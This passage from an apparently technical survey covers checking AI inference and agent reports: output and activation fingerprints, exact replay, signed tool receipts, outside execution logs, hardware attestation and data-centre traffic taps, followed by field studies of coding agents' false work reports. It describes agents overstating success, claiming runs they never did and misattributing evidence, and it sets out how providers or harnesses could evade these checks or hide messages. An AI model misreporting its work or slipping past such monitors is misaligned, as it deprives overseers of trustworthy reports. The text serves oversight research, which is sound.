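Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts, collecting about a million tokens for each configuration. Some runs followed the specification but used different processors or software. Others had one deliberate fault, such as weights rounded to four bits, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of altered batches a detector catches against the share of honest batches it wrongly flags, as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a random altered batch scores higher than a random honest one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They measure the area only where the detector flags at most 1% of honest batches, because false accusations can be harmful.

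Token-DiFR detected four-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, about a page of text. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the conversation in eight bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. Detection can take many tokens because an altered model often writes the same text as the original. With minor faults, more than 95% of tokens still matched the overseer's choice, so a single short reply may contain no evidence of a fault.

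The method did worse when the honest runs came from mixed hardware. For the largest model, the overseer's honest runs used both A100 and H200 processors, and rounding differences between the two hid the change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the provider and overseer used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Giving more weight to rare large mismatches also restored good performance on mixed hardware.

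The threshold also depends on a judgement about which software setups count as honest. When running the largest model, one popular software library produced rounding differences about as large as those from the eight-bit working memory. Karvonen and colleagues left this library out of their main honest group because including it would have made real alterations harder to detect. A provider that uses it in good faith could therefore fail the test.

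### Testing a service from outside

Many providers don't let customers set a seed. No seed is necessary at temperature zero, so an overseer can send its own questions at that setting and check whether each token was the model's most probable one. But a provider could run the right model for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others.

Other tests compare the pattern of a service's answers with the model's. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues' test takes one reply from the service and typically 100 from the overseer's own copy of the model, then ranks the service's reply among them by how likely the model was to write it. If the service runs the same model, its replies should be spread evenly across the ranks over many prompts. If they cluster near the bottom, something about the service's computation is different. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test can't reliably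 detect eight-bit weights.

*One Token Is Enough* proposes a test that needs only one-word answers. If an overseer asks a model hundreds of times to name a fruit, the model might answer "apple" 60% of the time and "mango" 25% of the time. Another model would probably give a different mix. The questions look ordinary, so a provider can't easily recognize them and treat them differently.

How well a test works can depend heavily on the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a simple program that uses only patterns of characters in replies. It separated four-bit from 16-bit versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model almost perfectly (AUC 1.00), but did barely better than guessing on the 8-billion-parameter model (AUC 0.53). It correctly identified which of nine companies had produced a text 13% of the time, compared with 11% by chance.

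### Activation fingerprints

A model's internal values, called activations, contain much more information than its text. Two versions of a model may choose the same token while their activations differ at every position. TOPLOC and a second method by Karvonen and colleagues, Activation-DiFR, use these differences to detect changes from far fewer tokens. Both require the provider to send a short fingerprint of its activations with each reply.

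TOPLOC takes the 128 largest values in the model's last layer, once every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues chose the largest values because rounding affects them least. Small values often come from subtracting two nearly equal numbers, and the result may be exactly zero on one machine but not on another. The provider finds a polynomial that fits the 128 positions and values and sends its coefficients, so it doesn't have to list the positions separately. The 128 coefficients take two bytes each, and the whole fingerprint takes 258 bytes. Sending all the last layer's values for those 32 tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

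To check a run with TOPLOC, the overseer runs the finished text through its own copy of the model, finds the largest values and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for rounding. In tests with four models, TOPLOC accepted every honest run and rejected every run by a different model. It also detected all three hidden instructions that Ong and colleagues added to the prompt, including one to always praise tacos. Honest runs passed even when the provider and overseer used different processors. But the margin between 16-bit and eight-bit arithmetic was small, and Ong and colleagues doubted that TOPLOC could reliably tell them apart on different hardware.

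In Activation-DiFR, the overseer and the provider instead compress their activations by multiplying them by the same random matrix. This turns thousands of numbers into a few, such as eight, while roughly preserving the distances between different sets of activations. The overseer then measures the distance between its compressed activations and the provider's. This method detected four-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. In the hardest test, with an eight-bit working memory and different processors on each side, Activation-DiFR needed about 7 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

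Neither fingerprint shows that the model generated the text. A provider can write any sentence, run it through the correct model and send the resulting activations, which will match the overseer's. If the provider of the overnight agent had itself typed "all runs completed" into the report, the fingerprint would still be valid.

A provider could write replies with a small model and run the large one over the finished text only to produce the fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Karvonen and colleagues argue that cheating this way saves little, since the provider still has to run the correct model, but running a model over finished text costs several times less than generating text with it. Also checking the tokens with Token-DiFR would make this cheating much harder, because the small model would have to choose nearly the same tokens as the large one.

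### Bit-exact replay

A dishonest provider could exploit a tolerance for small differences by hiding a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens, or by running secret requests in the same batch as reported ones. Cankaya argues that overseers don't need this tolerance, because the rounding is predictable once they know how the provider ran the model.

A replay that matches every bit requires knowing the model of graphics processor, the exact weights, how the provider divided the model among processors, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, and recording it takes one number per step. When Cankaya fixed these conditions, repeated runs gave identical results, even on two A100 cards from different cloud companies, except with a few programs that run quantised models and add numbers in whatever order they become ready.

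The overseer doesn't need the same processor either. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA processors on an ordinary CPU. In one test, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared from part of one layer of a Qwen model. Because the match is exact, a provider can commit to a normal cryptographic hash of values near the end of the computation. TOPLOC can't use such a hash because it has to allow for rounding differences.

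Rounding can also provide evidence of unreported requests, because an extra request makes the batch larger, which may change the last digits of the reported answers. But some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave the same digits, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Software that fixes the order of addition for all batch sizes would make honest replay simpler, but it would also remove this evidence.

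Replaying on CPUs is slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample. If a provider misreports 0.1% of its replies, a sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. Cankaya's estimates imply that checking that many each day would take about 30 server processors for typical conversations with a large model. However, the 3,200 replies would come from 50 batches of 64. If the provider falsified whole batches, the overseer would have only 50 independent draws, and the chance that the sample included a misreported reply would be about 5%.

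The CPU program doesn't yet cover processors from other companies or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. It also doesn't cover training.

### Proof-of-learning

The tolerance for rounding was already a problem in 2021, when Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way to check that someone had really trained a model. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in each segment between saves. The overseer picks some of the segments, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the next saved weights. If training took 100,000 steps and the trainer saved the weights every 1,000, replaying five segments would take 5% of the original work.

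Jia and colleagues suggested replaying the segments in which the weights changed most, since a forger would probably need some large jumps to reach the final model. Later researchers found that a forger could avoid this by inventing a series of saved weights with steps small enough that every replay ended within the permitted distance. This would take less computation than real training. Reducing the permitted distance would make forgery harder, but some honest trainers would then fail the check.

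Exact replay could remove the need for a tolerance. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a CPU to exactly repeat the matrix multiplications an NVIDIA processor performed during training or inference. Training also involves other operations, some of which add numbers in an unpredictable order. However, Cankaya notes that developers of frontier models already tend to prefer predictable alternatives.

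### Opening random paths

The replay methods above require the overseer to have the weights and enough hardware to run the model. In the protocol by Anchuri and colleagues, the overseer needs neither and holds only a commitment to the weights. The provider runs the model, commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree, and then opens the values along a random path from the output back to the input. At each neuron on the path, the overseer recalculates the activation from the opened weights and the previous layer's activations.

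This method is much faster than a full cryptographic proof. On a consumer graphics card, committing to a run of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds and checking it took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.36 seconds to check. The method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with zkLLM's 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the weights.

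The method of Anchuri and colleagues gains its speed by giving a weaker guarantee than a full proof. A full proof relies only on cryptographic assumptions, while their method also relies on an observation they call trace separation, that two neural networks with clearly different outputs also have different activations along almost any path. To test this, they compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version, whose weights are very similar. The activations differed in every layer they examined, including the early ones.

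The researchers also tried to forge activations that would make a different output look as if it came from the real model. They adjusted the activations using gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights during training. None of the roughly 3.5 million paths they checked came close to passing. But they designed these attacks themselves, and they say stronger ones may exist.

The protocol has no general guarantee against a provider that can change anything. For example, if the provider runs the correct model but alters one neuron in a layer of 4,096, a random path has only a 1 in 4,096 chance of passing through that neuron, so the overseer would need about 2,800 paths to have an even chance of catching the change. The protocol is much better suited to catching a provider that regularly uses a cheaper model, since each request gives the overseer another chance to detect it.

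### Alterations outside the tests

A detection experiment gives a separate result for each alteration researchers try, unlike a proof system's soundness, which covers every strategy a prover might use. Researchers often try large alterations. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes another auditing system, tests replacing a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one. A provider might instead retrain the right model to answer differently on one subject, and an overseer that never asks about that subject could easily miss the change.

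A test can also work well until somebody designs an attack against it. Karvonen and colleagues compared Token-DiFR with a simpler measure, the average of how unlikely each of the provider's tokens is under the overseer's model. The simpler measure could detect four-bit weights, given enough tokens. But when they adjusted the temperature of the four-bit model until this average matched the original model's, the measure did little better than guessing. Token-DiFR still detected the change, though this shows only that it withstands that attack.

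Providers may also recognise audits, just as provers may recognise planted tasks. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a provider that sends suspected tests to the advertised model and the rest to a cheaper one. It also cites a demonstration that a substitute model can learn to imitate the right answers to a limited set of test questions. An overseer can make this harder by checking replies that customers have already received, if it can get the seeds or fingerprints that go with them.

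The most important alteration to an agent's report may be a single word, such as "completed" in place of "failed". Token-DiFR detects small, widespread changes by averaging scores over thousands of tokens, so one false word has little effect. If the overseer caps scores at 10 and averages them over 5,000 tokens, one word adds at most 0.002 to the average. The overseer could look at the highest individual scores instead, but honest runs occasionally produce large mismatches too. Neither method would detect the false word if the model itself wrote "completed" about runs that had failed, because every token would match.

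## Execution records the AI system does not write

An overseer can catch a run falsely reported as "completed" without re-running it if something other than the AI system recorded what happened. In the overnight example, the recorder could be the job scheduler, the program that starts each experiment on the group's processors. Its log shows when each run started and how it ended, so a script can compare the log with the agent's table in seconds.

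A comparison between the agent's report and the execution log is only as reliable as the log, so the overseer has to know who could have changed the log and what the agent could have done without leaving an entry.

### Signed tool receipts

A language model can't run a program by itself. It writes a request, known as a tool call, and ordinary software called a runtime or harness carries it out and returns the output. The runtime can therefore record each call independently of the model.

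Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that works this way. Suppose the group gives its agent a tool that runs one experiment:

1. The model requests a run of method C with seed 7.

2. The runtime runs the experiment and gets an accuracy of 0.847.

3. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time, a hash of the inputs, a hash of the output and a few facts copied from the output, such as the accuracy.

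4. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't read. The signature is a hash of the receipt's contents combined with the key, so the model can't forge one.

5. The model receives the output and the receipt's ID. It writes its report and cites an ID for each claim.

6. A checking program looks up each ID, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

This exposes some false claims in the morning's report but not others:

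| The agent reports | What happened | Do the receipts expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Method C with seed 7 scored 0.847 | The run never took place | Yes, because it has no receipt |
| "All 400 runs completed" | Only 250 runs took place | Yes, because there are 250 receipts |
| A run scored 0.874 | The tool returned 0.847 | Yes, because the accuracies differ |
| Method B is unstable | Every run of method B used a bad setting | No, because the runs and scores are real |
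| The evaluation code passed its test | The test passes whatever the code does | No, because the test did run and pass |
| It ran 400 experiments in total | It ran 30 more through another machine | No, because those runs bypassed the runtime |

The first three rows assume that the group wrote the tool. If the agent can run any command, it could write a script that prints "accuracy 0.847" without training anything. The runtime would correctly record that the script ran and printed this line, and the receipt would be valid.

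NabaOS also has the model label each claim by its source, for example as a direct observation or an inference. For an inference, the checking program confirms only that the data behind it exist. Basu acknowledges that a model could get around the labelling scheme by consistently labelling its inferences as observations. Even honest models sometimes omit the labels; Claude supplied them about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%.

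To test NabaOS, Basu wrote 1,800 scenarios in four languages, each with simulated tool outputs and an agent's response. He inserted one of six kinds of error into 1,200 responses and left 600 correct. NabaOS caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of altered counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Its lowest detection rate was 78.4%, for sources the agent had never fetched. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative, a trained classifier, caught 68% of errors overall and wrongly flagged 10% of correct responses.

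Basu gives NabaOS's overall detection rate as 91%, but the rates for the six equally common kinds of error average 87%. These rates may not apply to the mistakes that real agents make, because the errors in the test were artificial. The paper's text also says that the signature protects the number of results a tool returned, but the formula leaves that number out. Under that formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the number without invalidating the signature, although anyone who had the full output could still detect the change from its hash.

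A genuine record can also be attached to the wrong claim, as in the agents' papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found reporting numbers from the wrong run. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a single hash to tie each claim to its place in the agent's answer, its source and the steps that led to it. In tests, this system caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a receipt to another claim or run. Storing citations and a log separately caught only 18% of the receipts moved to another claim.

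Checking whether the source supports the claim is a separate step. The basic test by Hu and colleagues accepts a claim if at least half of its words appear in the source, so it would accept the claim that method B beat method C even if the log entry said that method C beat method B. The test accepted all 16 claims that the researchers designed to fool it. A stricter version that looks for contradictions still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims.

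### A second record outside the harness

Both systems depend on the recording software being accurate. Relying on it is reasonable if the group runs that software itself. But if a company runs the agent and sends the group a report, the company holds the signing key and can sign receipts for experiments that never took place.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then modified one harness to falsify its log. In 14 runs it left out something the model had written, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not written. The harness protected its log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because it can only reveal changes made after the harness writes the log.

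Logs can be wrong without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends three at once, the harness rejects them and prompts it for a single call, but records neither the three calls nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified program, 19 logs had gaps from this or a similar cause, with no sign that anything was missing.

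Reading a log closely does not reliably show whether someone has altered it. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

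The researchers got much better results by keeping a second record outside the harness. One part logged every message between the harness and the model, and another logged every program the harness started and every file that changed. A script then compared this record with the harness's log. Anything that appeared only in the outside record was an omission, and anything only in the harness's log was an invention or an alteration.

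In a test on 84 new runs, with all the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. In an earlier test on 115 pairs of logs, it caught 109 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs under the rules chosen in advance. False alarms fell to one only after the researchers added exceptions for text that harnesses legitimately write themselves.

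A harness could also give the model false results. Dai and colleagues built one that changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the messages to and from the model agreed with the false log. But the outside record also contained the test program's exit code, a number returned when a program finishes, which usually shows whether it succeeded. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where the harness had a failed result to alter. A false accuracy in the overnight table would be harder to catch this way, because an experiment that finishes normally returns the same exit code whatever its score.

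Whoever keeps the outside record must also be honest. Dai and colleagues compared their record of 708 model calls with the model provider's copies, and every call matched exactly. An overseer that can obtain such copies doesn't have to trust the operator's record of those calls, but the copies don't show which programs the harness ran.

### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since they were written, and it is complete if nothing is missing. (This is unrelated to the completeness of a proof system.) Hash chains and signatures protect only integrity. A party that controls the whole log can still rewrite every entry and compute a new chain, so somebody else has to hold a recent hash of the log.

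Zhao argues that no cryptography can make an agent's own log prove that it is complete. An agent that runs 430 experiments and leaves out the 30 worst can produce the same log as one that runs only 400. A check that uses only the log must give the same result in both cases, so it can't safely certify either log as complete.

To confirm that the agent's log is complete, the overseer needs a second record that the agent doesn't control, written at a point that every relevant action has to pass through. The overseer then checks that every entry in each record appears in the other. If the scheduler is the only way to use the group's processors, its log will show all 430 jobs. If the agent can also log in to a processor directly, the scheduler's log may be incomplete too. A usage meter on the processors would help in that case, because it would record the two and a half hours of processor time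 that thirty extra runs take.

Gaps in the second record also matter. If the scheduler's log for one hour is lost, a run from that hour may appear only in the agent's table. Zhao would call the claim about this run undecidable, because a missing entry in a damaged log doesn't show that the run never happened. The overseer should report the lost log as a separate problem.

Zhao's conditions are logical requirements, illustrated with invented cases. The paper does not test how reliably auditors could apply them.

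### Receipts from the receiving service

Many of an agent's actions involve an outside service, such as a mail provider or a cloud company that rents out processors, and that service can keep a second record of them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello in which the service signs a receipt for each request it receives.

When the agent contacts a service, it presents a signed token that authorises it to act and contains the public encryption key of the agent's owner. The service carries out the request and writes a receipt with the time, the outcome and hashes of the request and response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and adds it to a public log built on a Merkle tree. The owner can later search the log for receipts that match the token.

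If the overnight agent rented its processors from a cloud company, the company would sign a receipt for each job. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge a receipt, whereas the operator of NabaOS can sign anything. But the receipts would not cover experiments on the operator's own machines, and a cloud company that colluded with the operator could sign false receipts.

An empty log could also mean either that the agent did nothing or that it acted without contacting any participating service. Even if all the receipts exist, the public log might return only ten out of twenty. Each of the ten would pass every check, and the owner would not know about the rest. Figuera suggests publishing receipts in several independent logs, downloading the whole log, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete. The first version of Sello does not guarantee any of these.

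Creating a receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking it took 0.28, with a simulated log in place of a public one. The main obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera says none do in 2026.

### Hardware attestation

If no independent service is involved, an overseer can still gain some assurance about the company's own runtime. Some processors can produce an attestation, a signed statement about which software they are running. In simplified form, it works like this:

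1. The chipmaker gives each processor a private signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

2. Before running each piece of software, the machine hashes it and combines the result with the previous hashes. With H for the hash function and "+" for joining two strings, the final value, called the measurement, is m3:

```
m1 = H(firmware)
m2 = H(m1 + H(operating system))
m3 = H(m2 + H(runtime))
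```

3. The runtime creates a pair of keys for signing receipts and keeps the private one in protected memory.

4. The overseer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a statement that contains m3, this number and the runtime's public key.

5. The overseer checks the signature and the chipmaker's certificate. It also checks that the statement contains its random number, so that the company can't reuse an old statement.

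6. The overseer compares m3 with the value it expects, which it can calculate from a copy of the software that it has inspected.

If the company changes one character of the runtime to make it sign false receipts, m3 will no longer match. If everything matches, the overseer has good evidence that receipts signed with that key come from the runtime it inspected.

The measurement covers only the software as it was loaded, so m3 stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the runtime to take control. The overseer also has to trust the chipmaker to have designed the processor correctly and protected its keys. An overseer that doesn't inspect the software itself also has to trust whoever supplied the expected value.

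The verifier must also trust the people with physical access to the machine, who often work for the company being checked. Published physical attacks have broken some implementations, and chipmakers have generally responded that these products are not designed to resist such attacks. Tee and Happel raise a similar concern about keys stored on graphics processors in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose identifying each processor by its physical characteristics instead, and their method correctly re-identified up to 100% of processors in small tests. This would show which processor is responding, but not which software it is running.

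### Data centres run by rivals

Attestation is a poor fit for an agreement between rival governments, because neither is likely to trust a processor made by the other or by the other's suppliers. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that inspecting the processors would not solve this. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

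Cankaya's design therefore lets each side use its own processors. Both sides need to trust only a few simple parts, such as optical splitters, which copy a signal by joining strands of glass and contain no electronics. In this setting the prover is the government or company that owns the data centre, and the overseer is its rival:

1. Devices called network taps hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers. Only the hashes go to the overseer, and the prover stores the traffic.

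2. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the taps send. The prover recalculates the hashes to make sure that the taps aren't leaking its secrets.

3. Later, the overseer chooses some of the hashes at random. The prover must supply the matching traffic to an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. If it can't, it fails the check.

4. These computers include separate sets trusted by the prover, the overseer and a third party. Each set re-runs the computation behind the traffic and checks whether it followed the agreed rules, for instance by using an approved model.

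5. If the sets agree, they release a short result, such as a list of the hashes they checked. If they disagree, they release nothing, and the two sides investigate.

Re-running a large model requires fast processors, which are too complex for either side to verify fully. Cankaya proposes giving such a processor the inputs but not the output that the prover reported, so that a sabotaged processor can't just copy the expected answer. A simple, trusted device then compares its output with the reported one.

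Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, work out the tap in more detail. A prover could hide messages in the exact timing of its traffic, in tiny variations in the light signal or in unused parts of the data packets. Hashing the contents doesn't prevent this, so their device also removes these hidden signals. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

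Another proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, also routes all traffic through a device that records commitments. The overseer then challenges randomly chosen outputs, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts each one well. Whatever the computation fails to predict could carry hidden information. For example, if it leaves two equally likely choices for a word, the prover could use the choice to send one bit. A thousand such words could carry 125 bytes, far too little for a model's weights but enough for a short message. Exact replay, which Cankaya has demonstrated under controlled conditions, would leave the prover no such choices in the model's output.

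The complete systems exist only on paper, but engineers have built some of the parts or close equivalents. Cankaya's overview describes their state:

| Part | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Copying network traffic | Commercial taps, including 60 devices at Deutsche Börse, a stock exchange operator | Tests on the fastest data-centre links and protection against state attackers |
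| Hashing traffic at full speed | Published circuit designs | A commercial product, as far as Cankaya knows |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A research prototype on a programmable switch | A version with its logic fixed in hardware |
| Replaying computations exactly | A proof-of-concept program | A program fast enough for routine use |
| Isolated checking computers | Simpler systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A version that can run AI models securely |
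| Blocking radio and power-line leaks | Expensive equipment for secret facilities | Cheap equipment suitable for whole data centres |

Training is harder to monitor than ordinary use of a model. A group of a few hundred processors can serve a model while sending little more than text and files through the taps. Training may connect processors across a whole data centre, so the overseer would need either a much larger monitored area or taps on the extremely fast links between processors. None of these designs would detect training in a data centre the overseer doesn't know about.

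## Field studies of coding agents' work reports

Few people who use AI agents have an independent record to check the agents' reports against. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug usually reads the agent's summary, then tries the program to find out whether the summary was right. Researchers have now collected thousands of conversations between developers and coding agents, so they can study false reports in ordinary use.

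Some of the early examples described work that never happened. In April 2025 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model had no tools for running code, but it often claimed to have run Python programs, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. In another conversation it said it had tested a large number and found it was prime. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying error. Anyone who knew that the model couldn't run code could tell immediately that these claims were false.

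Current coding agents can run code, and their false reports often accompany work they actually did. These reports are harder to check because the overseer has to find out which parts are true.

### Reports that developers disputed

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They looked for episodes in which a developer visibly objected to the agent's actions or had to correct it. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the quoted evidence supported. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

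Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common, and an episode could have more than one label. The category covers false claims of success, reports of actions the agent didn't take, and exaggerations of how much the agent had covered, but not predictions that turned out wrong. In one episode, a developer asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item. The agent replied that all ten items were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

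The 22.58% is a share of disputes, so it doesn't show how often agents' reports are false. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained a disputed report. The share with a false report could be higher, because the conversations don't show problems that developers missed, or fixed without mentioning.

The second pass rejected about 4,900 proposed episodes in which an agent was accused of not doing something, because the log might not have recorded the agent's actions. Some of these may be further cases of agents reporting work they never did, but the conversations don't contain enough information to tell.

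Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate self-reporting by the agents. The growing share doesn't mean false reports became more frequent. If objections fell from 100 to 60 per thousand messages and the share about self-reporting rose from 20% to 25%, disputed reports would fall from 20 to 15 per thousand messages.

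The rise in share may also partly reflect a change in how people use agents. Developers tend to give agents larger tasks in command-line sessions than in code editors. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66% of episodes in command-line sessions and 20.36% in editors. The command-line sessions came mostly from the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

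### Claims that agents took back

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined more closely what was wrong with such reports. They started from 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations of inaccurate self-reporting and found the full reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. They kept the 395 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then corrected or admitted were wrong.

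An admission is weak evidence by itself, since models sometimes agree with mistaken users. Yang and colleagues therefore also compared each claim with the original request and the records of the agent's work. They set aside 56 claims because the records didn't show what state the work had been in, and sorted the other 339 into categories developed from the mismatches. Two of the researchers labeled the claims independently, and their agreement averaged 0.757 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

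They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so an unfaithful claim can be true. The term is broader than "overclaim", which means a report of work or completion that the system's own execution record contradicts. Faithfulness in this sense concerns what the agent did, whereas the faithfulness of an explanation concerns how a model reached its answer.

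| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | An agent said all its changes to a web page were in place, but it had updated one form and missed two other sets of controls |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | An agent said the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, but there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, although its observations didn't single out that component |
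| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | An agent said its fix was running and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

The proportions may differ among false claims that nobody challenged. A user who tries a feature and sees it fail knows at once that "done" was wrong. A wrong explanation of why the feature failed may go unnoticed, especially if the next repair happens to work. The 69.3% may therefore be higher than the share of all false claims that overstate success.

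### Passing tests and the wrong branch

In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a software project. The contributor had made them in a fork, a separate copy of the project, and the pull request displayed whatever was in one branch of that fork. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done."

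But the agent had pushed the work to a new branch in the main project, so the pull request hadn't changed. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under a different branch name, which didn't help either. It eventually worked out that it had been using the wrong repository, pushed the work to the contributor's fork and confirmed that the pull request had changed.

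The tests ran and passed, and the first push succeeded, so the agent had not invented anything. A signed receipt for the test run would have been valid, and the tests would have passed again if an overseer had re-run them. But "done" meant that the merged code was in the pull request, and the tests would have passed whether or not it was there. Looking at the pull request would have shown within seconds that the claim was false. When judging evidence for a claim, an overseer can ask whether it would have looked any different if the claim were false.

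In 56 of the 339 claims, agents mistook an edit or a partial check for proof that something worked. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a simple stand-in for the program it had to connect to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent said the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung as soon as the user tried it with the real program.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported that start-up worked with the stand-in and that it hadn't yet checked the real program. That report would have kept the useful result and shown the user what to test next. Their suggestion is still untested. They also warn against rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims, because an agent could then do well by leaving out work it did.

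### What a false report costs

To measure the time and effort these problems took, Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases from the first false report to the last activity that dealt with it. The user sent a median of three further messages, and the agent spent a median of 5.6 minutes responding and running tools. Some cases took far longer, which raised the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. In the slowest tenth, the agent spent more than 32 minutes.

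These times leave out the gaps before each user message, when the user may have been reading, testing or doing something else, so the user's own time could be much greater. The figures also include finishing and repairing the software. Much of that work would have been necessary even if the first report had been accurate, so the figures don't isolate the time lost to the false statement.

Yang and colleagues labelled 40% of the users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. The figure was still 31% after they excluded the messages in which users first challenged a claim. But some of those users may have been annoyed by the broken software rather than the report.

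Agents rarely fix problems unprompted. Among the episodes of all kinds in which Tang and colleagues could see a resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 3% and only after the developer objected in 91%. In the rest, the developer took over.

### A random sample of reports

Cases that begin with a complaint can't show how often reports are wrong, so Yang and colleagues also drew 500 random sessions from SWE-chat and took one work report from each where they could. After removing unsuitable reports, they found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the remaining 435 (37.24%). Allowing only for sampling error, the true rate could be roughly 33% to 42%.

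The unfaithful claims were concentrated in a minority of reports. The researchers later tested a detector on 409 reports, which averaged about six claims each. Their published rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in these reports, or 20.5%, were unfaithful. If each claim had an independent 20.5% chance of being unfaithful, around 70% of reports would contain at least one unfaithful claim, but the researchers found one in only 37%. Of the 162 affected reports, 100 had two or more. An overseer who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest of it.

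The 37.24% figure depends on the annotators' judgement. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, which is a weaker check than two people labelling them separately. When the annotators couldn't settle a claim from the records, they left it unresolved, and they counted a report with only unresolved claims as having no unfaithful ones. The true share could therefore be higher. Controlled tests such as OverclaimBench are useful partly because researchers can know in advance what the agent should report.

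The percentage also doesn't reflect how serious each unfaithful claim is. A report counts as unfaithful whether it contains a miscounted list or a false claim that a security fix is running, although only the second is likely to do much damage.

The sample may not represent other agents or users either. SWE-chat contains sessions from public projects whose developers chose to share their logs. Claude models wrote about 95% of the SWE-chat responses that Tang and colleagues annotated. Those sessions date from January to April 2026, and the accuracy of newer models' work reports may differ.

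### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues also built a program, FaithDetector, to find unfaithful claims automatically. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and works like this:

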